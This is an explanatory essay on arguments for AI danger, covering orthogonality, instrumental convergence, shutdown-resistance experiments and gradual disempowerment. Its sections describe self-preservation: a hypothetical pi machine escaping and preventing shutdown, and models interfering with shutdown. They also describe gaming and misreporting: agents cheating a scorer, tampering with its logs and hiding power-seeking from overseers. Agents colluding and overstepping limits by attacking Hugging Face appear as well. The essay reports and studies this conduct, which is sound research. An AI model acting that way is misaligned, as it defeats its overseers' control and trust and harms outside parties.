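Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager, thought people should not choose a superintelligence's values. He could not work out what the ultimate good was, so he wanted to create greater intelligence and leave the question to it. He argued that if the Singularity was evil, superintelligent beings would notice and stop. If they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so good that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree. He called it "a hideously bad idea to program an AI with arbitrary goals", since a machine told to serve humans might come to attach new meanings to "serve" and "humans". He admitted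 that his argument assumed moral questions have true answers, and that he "could be suicidally wrong" if they don't.

Even if moral questions have true answers, Yudkowsky's argument has a gap. It requires superintelligent beings to care about the right answer as well as find it, but a swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

He later gave up this view, and described how in a series of autobiographical blog posts in September 2008. In one, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled having believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. He had assumed, without noticing, that for any right action, some argument could persuade every possible mind to take it. Around 2000 he began planning for the possibility that no such argument existed, at first only as a precaution. By his account, it took him some years more to accept that this was the main problem,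 and that the AI he had hoped to build could have been a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky illustrated a similar error with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed monstrous insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably thought of the women as attractive in themselves and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. In 1998, Yudkowsky had likewise thought of moral arguments as persuasive in themselves, to any kind of mind.

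### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quoted that illustration and generalized the separation between intelligence and values. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. That definition makes the thesis easier to accept. A route planner uses the same method to find the quickest way to a hospital as it does to a bank its user intends to rob.

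Some philosophers would object that a fully rational being would grasp the moral facts and act on them. Bostrom had several replies, any one of which would be enough. David Hume may have been right that beliefs never move anybody to act without a desire. Even if some beliefs can move people to act on their own, a strong enough desire could override them. A mind could be extremely good at planning without forming the relevant moral beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

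Nick Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan extremely well, for example by scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays. To predict what a machine will do, people need to know how well it plans, whether or not they would call it rational.

The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis only concerns which minds are possible. A superintelligence could care only about the number of grains of sand on a beach, or it could care about human welfare more reliably than any human does. The thesis implies that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but it doesn't establish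 how likely either outcome is.

In 1998 Bostrom wondered why anybody would choose to build a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi. By 2012 he thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values, and he worried that people might end up with one for that reason.

### Instrumental convergence

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had explained four years earlier why even a machine that counts sand might be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

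His example, in the transcript of a ten-minute talk published as Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot that plays chess. He assumed only that the robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, and reasoned from there:

- The robot has a reason to improve itself, since a better algorithm will help in every future game. If its designers block access to its code, that is one more problem for it to solve. It could write a second program to do the calculations that it cannot do itself.
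- It has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being any better off.
- It has a reason to protect its goal. If someone altered a book-loving machine so that it liked burning books, the result would be terrible by the machine's present standards.
- It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't play chess after that.
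- It has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost anything.

Omohundro said that such a robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He was surprised by how angrily some audiences reacted. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about switching off the robot.

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He claimed that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means make success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations. His list of these means was close to Omohundro's, but he was more careful in several places. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, fill in their tax returns to save themselves trouble, without feeling any urge to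 do it.

He also doubted that every agent would make itself consistent. An agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never meets one, it may lose very little. Even intelligence may not be worth maintaining. For example, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom also had a partial answer to Vinge's worry that minds which merge and divide might have no lasting self. He agreed that software agents might lack one, and suggested that they would then care more about keeping the same goal than about keeping any particular copy running. An observer could still ask what the programs were trying to achieve, even if it was unclear how many minds there were.

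Orthogonality and instrumental convergence together predict conflict. A superintelligence might have any of a huge number of goals, most of which have nothing to do with people. More matter and energy would help it achieve most of these goals, and so would preventing interference. People use some of that matter and energy, and they might interfere. Bostrom noted that humans might or might not be a threat to such an agent, but "they certainly constitute physical resources".

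Nobody could say in advance which steps the agent would take. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might come up with very strange plans, perhaps using physics that humans have not discovered. As with the stronger chess player, an observer can predict what the agent will work towards without predicting its moves. Predictions about the agent's goals should improve as it becomes more intelligent, because it will be less likely to overlook something useful.

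### A machine that calculates pi

Suppose a company builds a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It calculates a trillion digits a day, and the company plans to switch it off after 30 days. On day 20, the machine finds a way to copy itself onto a computer elsewhere. If the attempt succeeds, the copy will run unnoticed for ten years and produce another 3,650 trillion digits. If it fails, the company will switch the machine off immediately.

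If the machine does nothing, it will get another 10 trillion digits before day 30. If it tries to escape with a probability *p* of success, it will get an average of 3,650*p* trillion. Trying to escape therefore serves its goal better whenever *p* is greater than 10/3,650, or about 0.27%. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt will probably fail, but it still yields an average of 365 trillion digits.

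The machine would take over someone else's computer for the same reason it would use a faster method of multiplication. This involves no hostility, and the machine's calculation does not include people. If it could build its own computers, it would have the same reason to take land and electricity.

The example also shows why a good record might be misleading. A machine with a 0.2% chance of escaping will obey. If an upgrade raises the chance to 0.3%, the machine will try to escape, even though its goal is the same. Tests of the weaker version would have shown only obedience. Bostrom warned that a machine might cooperate for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, then take "a sinister turn" when something else produced more.

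Giving a machine a limited goal may not stop it from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom considered a machine that must make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99% sure, a further check might make it 99.9% sure, and another 99.99%. Each gain is smaller than the last but never quite zero, so a machine that maximises its expected success will keep acquiring equipment for more checks, as long as it attaches no penalty to using extra resources. With even a small penalty, it would soon stop.

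The company could also change the goal. Suppose the new goal counts only digits calculated on the machine's own computer before day 30. A copy elsewhere would then contribute nothing, and a failed escape would lose the last 10 trillion digits, so the machine will stay where it is, however intelligent it becomes.

This repair is incomplete. If the company decides to switch the machine off on day 25, the machine would lose five days of work, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The company must also find out whether the machine has the new goal or a different one that looked the same in every test.

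### What changed since 1993

The table compares this reasoning with Vinge's.

| | Vinge's essay | The goal-based case |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Machines, networks, people joined to computers, biologically enhanced people | Mainly artificial agents that pursue goals |
| Source of harm | A great difference in ability, judged by how people treat animals, and inherited human aggression in enhanced people | Goals that leave out what people care about, and means that are useful for almost any goal |
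| What people can predict | Very little, and mostly by analogy | Some of the agent's aims, but not its particular actions |
| Role of competition | Defeats bans and strict safety rules | May make developers careless, but a single machine without rivals could still cause the harm |
| Remedy | Shape the initial conditions, especially through intelligence amplification | Give machines goals that are safe for people, and check that they have them |

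Arguments about machine goals give a reason to expect harm that the comparison with animals could not, because goals indicate what a more capable mind would do with its advantage.

The later arguments also suggest that researchers can make a machine safer by changing its goals. If the danger came from the difference in ability, the only remedy would be to make machines less able, which Vinge thought competition would prevent. In the pi example, the machine became safer without becoming less intelligent. Vinge had considered building in rules, but he pictured them as restraints that would hold a machine back. A machine with suitable goals would have no reason to look for a way around such rules.

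However, the goal-based argument covers fewer of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom suggested that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. But the argument is of little help with a network of millions of users until someone can identify the network's goals, which is hard to do.

### Would most goals lead to a grab for power?

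Philosophers have questioned almost every step from "power is useful" to "machines will take over". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

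Only the third claim would make instrumental convergence a reason to expect catastrophe, but most of the arguments support the first. Thorstad pointed out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The pi machine would rob the bank because it has only one goal. If machines have several goals, as people do, their behavior depends on how much weight they give to each.

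Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about countries. Most states want power, but they don't try to wipe out every other state, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in other states.

The pi machine can be given a little concern of this kind. Suppose it counts the harm an escape attempt would do to people as equal to losing 500 trillion digits. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth only 365 trillion digits, so the machine obeys. But if it could escape to a million computers at once, the same chance would be worth 365 million trillion digits, and it would make the attempt despite its concern for people.

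Thorstad called a problem of this kind "rapid swamping". He thought that people who expect catastrophe have to show that real machines would be like this, and that they have not done so. A machine's concern for people would survive if each extra digit mattered less to the machine than the one before, or if the machine gave more weight to greater harm. Whether a small amount of kindness is enough therefore depends on details of a machine's goals that nobody can yet determine by examining it.

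Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power. Thorstad examined the best-known result, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a much simplified version, an agent can either shut down permanently or keep running and later choose among nine other outcomes. If somebody knows nothing about the agent's goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to keep running is 90%. The real theorem covers all the ways of shuffling a fixed set of rewards among the possible states. For most of the shuffles, keeping options open does at least as well as giving them up.

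In one objection, Thorstad added a place he called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has 90 of these states and the real world has nine outcomes, the same way of counting gives the agent about a 91% chance of choosing Dreamland. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, people can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, because an agent would regard one sheep as much like another, then counting outcomes was never a good reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown.

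This is a good objection to the counting, but it weakens the informal argument less, which depends on a machine having more worth doing while running than while switched off. Dreamland would be useless to a machine built to calculate pi, however many sheep it contained, unless the machine could calculate there.

Thorstad also objected that the theorem shows too little about actual machines. An agent acts on the goals it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them may not matter. An agent that wants to save the whales would also want to keep its options open, and that is no reason to fear it.

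In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used ordinary decision theory to ask what an agent called Sia would do if her desires were random. He found that she would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, let her keep her present desires and give her more choices later.

The biases can be fairly small. Suppose Sia can have outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and that her desire for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. She will choose the coin toss about 29% of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35% of the time, because the toss is worth the average of two numbers, and an average is less likely to be the highest value. Her bias towards having more choices is stronger than her bias against the coin toss. If one option leads to a single outcome and another lets her choose between two, she will take the second option two times out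 of three.

These biases can also conflict. An attempt to overpower humanity might give Sia more choices if it succeeded, but it would leave a lot to chance. In an earlier draft, Gallow concluded that if her desires were random, nobody should think her more likely than not to promote her own survival or acquire resources.

Some critics answered that none of Gallow's models included the kind of action Bostrom had in mind, such as gathering resources now for later decisions. Others objected to his assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another. A machine that values paperclips will like all worlds with many paperclips, and steel helps it reach nearly all of them. In comments on his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replied that he had used the most natural way of spreading probabilities over Sia's desires, and asked his critics which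 alternative they would prefer.

"Almost any goal" has no exact meaning without a way to count goals, and the choice of method can change the result. But his critics were surely right that real goals group similar worlds together, which makes resources look much more useful.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rational agents would protect their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue something it wants, because it no longer wants it. This is true after the change, but the agent has to decide beforehand, when it still has the old goal and can foresee that less of it will be achieved if the agent abandons it. An agent that chooses the option it expects to be best by its current standards would therefore keep its goal, as Gallow's calculations also suggest.

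Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to work out how much of the original idea still holds. Like most writers on the subject, he assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. An option that gives an agent access to everything another option does, and more, is at least as good for every possible goal, and in that sense power is useful to any agent.

But most choices are not like this. If one option leads to outcomes 1 and 2 and another leads to 3 and 4, neither gives the agent more power in a way that matters for every goal, so an observer has to know the goal to predict the choice. Similarly, an observer would need to know what a person wanted to predict whether they would choose a fortune or a seat in parliament.

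Tarsney thought that the idea becomes more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that power would let it bring about almost any outcome it might want. The objections may therefore apply less to Vinge's subject, because superhuman minds are the most likely to get such a chance. The machines people can safely study today may also reveal little about machines that could gain that much power. Tarsney was not sure how much weight to give the whole argument, partly because he did not know how hard it would be to give machines suitable values.

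### Do trained systems have goals?

Developers train modern AI systems, often by rewarding certain behaviour, and have to find out afterwards what goals a system has learned. A superintelligence trained this way could therefore have a goal that nobody would deliberately give it, such as making park benches.

Thorstad described two ways this goes wrong. The first is rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few tomato plants that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The second is that an agent learns a goal that fits its training but not the world outside. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

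These are small versions of the serious mistake that Bostrom mentioned in 1998. Thorstad did not think they showed that large mistakes were likely. The agents in most of these experiments were very simple, and modern language models know much more about what people want. He tried an old example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already some way behind the best. In the example, a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test more treatments. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

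That is good evidence against the old idea of a machine that takes every order literally. It is weaker evidence about what a machine would do, because the model only had to say what was right. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else. Thorstad's supporters could reply that developers also train models to act on these values, though experiments are needed to show how well that works.

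Correcting bad behaviour may not be enough either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that seeking power often leads to results that developers reward. If developers punish power-seeking whenever they see it, a system may learn to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching.

A more basic doubt is whether trained systems have lasting goals at all. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become consistent maximisers because inconsistency wastes resources. Tarsney was sceptical of such arguments, and Thorstad noted that it may not be obvious that AI agents optimise goals. The same language model can produce arguments for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next, so it hardly resembles the pi machine.

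Still, companies now put language models inside programs that let the models plan, use computers and respond to what happens. The pi machine needed its goal for only 30 days. An AI agent that persistently pursues each task it is given until it finishes might cause some of the same trouble without any goal that outlasts the task.

### Two tests of the idea

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would resist being switched off. They gave models a series of easy mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. The model could continue normally, or it could interfere with the shutdown and finish the series.

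In early tests, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Later versions of the experiment covered more models, and in some set-ups a model interfered in up to 97% of runs despite instructions not to.

This looks like what Omohundro predicted. The researchers had not asked the models to stay switched on, but a model that is off cannot finish its problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected a simpler explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions and prioritized the problems. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in their tests. The Palisade researchers also found that the results depended heavily on the wording, but some models still interfered with the shutdown after quite clear instructions.

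The two explanations overlap more than the argument suggests. Omohundro's robot also resists shutdown because someone gave it a task, without needing a separate fear of death. But if one clear sentence is usually enough to stop a model, its attachment to the task is weak and much easier to correct than he expected. The models are also from 2025, and the shutdown was part of an exercise with little at stake.

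In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face and did real damage outside the test. An automatic scorer judged the agents' work in the evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents behaved as they did. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

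According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

Almost all of this fits the goal-based case. The agents had the ordinary aim of getting a high score. They sought information, access and allies because these were useful. They harmed an outside company because it had something they could use, and there is no sign that they disliked it. The attack also fits the idea that the kinds of means an agent will use are easier to predict than its particular actions, since it would have been hard to guess that the agents would set up a message board.

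That reading calls for caution, because the evaluation already involved breaking into computer systems, which was close to what the agents ended up doing. They wanted to succeed at a test, and the investigators did not find that they were trying to survive it or gain lasting power. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong also describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and refused to join in. If instrumental convergence fully explained the behavior, that agent should have reached the same conclusion as the others, since it had the same task.

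The evidence has limits too. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the transcripts were not always a reliable record of what an agent had done. A LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

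The dispute matters because the right remedy depends on the cause. If the agents got out only because the barriers were weak, OpenAI can build stronger ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers did not think better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. If they are right, developers also have to change what the agents try to do, which requires knowing where the behaviour came from.

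The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how researchers could find the cause. They would run the same models in similar situations and search the training data to see how often the models had met, and perhaps benefited from, comparable opportunities. They could then remove parts of that data, retrain the models and check whether the behaviour went away. If it did, the agents had probably learned it from particular examples. Omohundro's explanation would look much stronger if agents kept rediscovering the same methods without those examples.

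## Can competition alone support a case for danger?

Vinge had no theory of what a machine would want, but one remark in his essay describes a danger that hardly depends on what machines want. He reported Drexler as saying that, given all that nanotechnology could do, "perhaps governments would simply decide that they no longer need citizens". These are human governments, and no machine has to rebel. Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that states have needed people as workers because human labour was the basis of their power, so a state whose machines did all the work could get rid of people without losing power.

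Vinge left this as an aside in brackets. Elsewhere in the essay he predicted that automation would take over more and more skilled jobs, until productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He listed this trend among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity but never connected it with Drexler's remark. Some recent writers have connected the two, and they rely much more on competition than on the machines' goals.

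### Selection among machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection will shape AI systems much as it shapes animals. He directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Natural selection does not require genes. It requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies want different things from AI, so they will create many versions. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught.
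2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify systems that worked, or train new ones with the same methods and data.
3. Differential fitness: some versions spread faster than others. Companies buy more copies of the agents that make money, and their rivals imitate them. An agent that is awkward to remove will also tend to last longer than one its owner can easily switch off.

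Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the change in its average value over one generation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose *z* is 1 for agents that will break the law when doing so benefits them and 0 for the rest. Each lawbreaking agent leaves 1.1 copies and each law-abiding agent leaves 1. If half the agents are of each type, the covariance is 0.025 and *w̄* is 1.05, so the lawbreakers' share rises by about 2.4 percentage points in one generation. Even if they start at 1% of the population, they become the majority after 49 generations. With a new generation every month, that takes about four years.

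Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends harm. He expects selfish agents to become the most influential.

The three conditions are easy to meet, however, and we can infer little from them about which traits will spread. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is web browsers, which competition improved. Breeders made dogs gentler than wolves because people wanted gentle dogs. To show that selection is dangerous, Hendrycks has to show that dangerous traits give a competitive advantage.

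His main reason is close to Vinge's claim that rivals would prefer less restricted machines, since an agent with weaker constraints has more options. He adds that customers judge an agent by how useful it seems, so an agent that hides its failures may outsell an honest one. He also gives the historical example of the chess program Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could read. Developers gave up that transparency when neural networks performed better. Competition therefore led them to give up something that helps with safety, though nobody was choosing systems for their willingness to deceive.

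Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with hungry members of their group. Hendrycks replies that the usual reasons animals cooperate would not help people much. Animals return favours while each has something to offer, but humans might have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI system's closest relatives would be other AI systems.

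This argument still involves machine goals, but it gives another account of where bad ones might come from. Bostrom worried that designers would make a mistake, whereas Hendrycks thinks that even if some designers get the goals right, the market may favour the ones who don't.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about the machines. In its scenario, people lose control of their civilisation even if each AI system does roughly what its owner asks.

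Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. They give two reasons: people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without them.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. If machines did the work more cheaply, people would lose wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. People might still live well on dividends or state payments while having less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and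 energy until people could not afford necessities.

Ideas have also depended on people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. A belief that is bad for its followers' survival tends to end up with few followers. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of a culture, a belief that was disastrous for humans could thrive without any human followers.

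Governments have depended on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence that this dependence matters comes from countries whose governments get their money from oil. Those governments need less cooperation from their citizens and tend to give them less say.

*Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway is a better test of the idea. It has a great deal of oil and is among the most democratic countries, so oil money does not by itself make a government neglect its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which is some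 support for acting early.

The three systems can also weaken each other. If people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the economy would serve people only if the state did.

Drexler imagined governments deciding that they no longer needed citizens. In this scenario, nobody has to make that decision.

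### Ten banks and two armies

Suppose ten banks of equal size use AI to assess business loans. Nine of them require a human officer to approve every loan, and the tenth lets the AI decide. The officers are slow and expensive, so the nine banks grow by 5% a year and the tenth grows by 20%. The tenth bank makes about 30% of all loans after ten years and about 62% after twenty, so AI then decides most loans even though the other nine banks never changed their policy.

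The owners of all ten banks may think it dangerous for an economy to hand out credit for reasons that no person understands. But an owner who dismisses the officers gets all the extra growth and bears only part of the danger, and keeping the officers at one bank would hardly slow the change.

It may also be hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Once machines set the pace, a business needs more of them to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. After twenty years, the tenth bank may have nobody who can assess a loan.

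Hendrycks gives a military example. Two countries are at war, and one is giving its AI systems more freedom to act. The other country's leaders estimate that doing the same carries a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, but that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse. Many leaders would take that risk. If both countries take it and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control. Both would be safer if neither took the risk, and their positions against each other would probably be no worse.

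In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, competition ends when one team builds the machine. Here it continues afterwards, because each new task is another chance to gain an advantage by leaving people out of the work.

### Can rules change the result?

Competition has no fixed direction, because it favours whatever the rules make profitable. A law that required every bank to keep its loan officers would remove the tenth bank's advantage, and the banks would compete over something else. Similarly, if inspectors found and removed 15% of the lawbreaking agents' copies in each generation, each lawbreaker would leave only 0.935 copies on average, and the type would die out.

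Hendrycks accepts this and suggests regulating AI as strictly as governments regulate aircraft. He also proposes a "Leviathan", an alliance of AI systems and people that would restrain any system that tried to seize power. He admits that the members might conspire against humans or that one system might become stronger than the rest combined.

Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They recommend limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that imposes costly limits may fall behind one that does not. Like Vinge's argument about bans, this argument is stronger for armies than for banks, because a government can refuse a licence to a foreign lender that uses AI instead of loan officers.

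### Who would still be in control?

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might concentrate power, wrote a detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He pointed out that if machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. On American figures, their share of income would rise from about 40% to 100%. They could have AI systems invest the money for them, and governments could tax any wages that machines did earn. Some people would become enormously rich and powerful, and people who had lived on wages would depend on their generosity. That would be very bad, but humanity would not have lost control.

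One reply is that legal ownership may stop giving anyone control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I, for example, fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed.

Davidson also doubted that leaders would let competition ruin them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. They deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Honest AI systems would warn them what was coming and could help them negotiate. He guessed that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

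I find this argument persuasive about the owners' incentives but less so about their behaviour. Governments have had good advice about climate change for decades, yet global emissions have kept rising. Climate change requires many more countries to cooperate, but the leaders of two rival powers might also prefer to win now and worry about control later.

Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several competing blocs. Most customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on honest advice start fewer AI companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. He found this more plausible than he had expected. But the machines in it are not really serving their users, and he thought people would probably use AI to correct the problem before it fully developed.

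People who own nothing can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and to regulate AI. They could also tax it. The law gives them that power now, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that voters have less influence when politicians rely on AI to write the laws and the government no longer has to fear strikes or mutinies.

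*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this disagreement easier to judge by separating dependence on machines from disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Airline passengers depend completely on the pilot, but they can choose another airline next time. In the bank example, the number of automated loans would therefore matter less than whether the government could still order the banks to bring back human loan officers, and whether anyone could still do the job.

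Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but he thought they left out reactions that would slow the process, such as political movements against AI. He expected serious social conflict, and he proposed the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by expecting the technological singularity, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by believing it will fail. If he is right, the upheaval could start before anyone builds a superhuman mind.

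The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not stop the process. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion. Conflict would not always help either, because a government that feared unrest would have more reason to automate its police. Still, opposition makes the outcome much less certain than it would be in a steady slide.

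### What Vinge's essay left unexplained

Like Vinge, these writers think that competition can produce a result nobody wants, even without malice. Vinge used competition to explain why people would build superhuman minds and leave them unrestricted. He used humans' treatment of animals to explain why that would be bad for people. Leonard Dung similarly argues in *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* that competition ensures somebody builds powerful AI and that misaligned goals make it deadly. Kulveit and colleagues use competition to explain the harm as well. They can do this because they first ask why institutions have treated people tolerably well, which Vinge never did.

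Their argument also covers cases that theories about machine goals handle badly, such as networks and people working with computers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams have what Vinge called intelligence amplification, and the workers competing with them don't. Amplification may keep the people who have it in charge, but it gives institutions as little reason to look after everyone else as AI alone would.

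The argument does not depend on a hard takeoff either. Vinge was hopeful about a slow transition because people would have time to think, and Davidson likewise expected them to deal with problems as they appeared. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose the means to respond during that time.

A case for danger can therefore be made without a theory of machine goals. Competition requires competitors with goals, but these can be companies and states, as long as they can get profit and military strength without people. If machines replace most human labour and nobody changes the rules, competition is a good reason to expect most people to lose influence, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to lose it. For everyone to lose influence, the few people who own and command the machines must either fail to cooperate with each other or find that the machines no longer serve them. In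 the second case, the machines' goals matter again.
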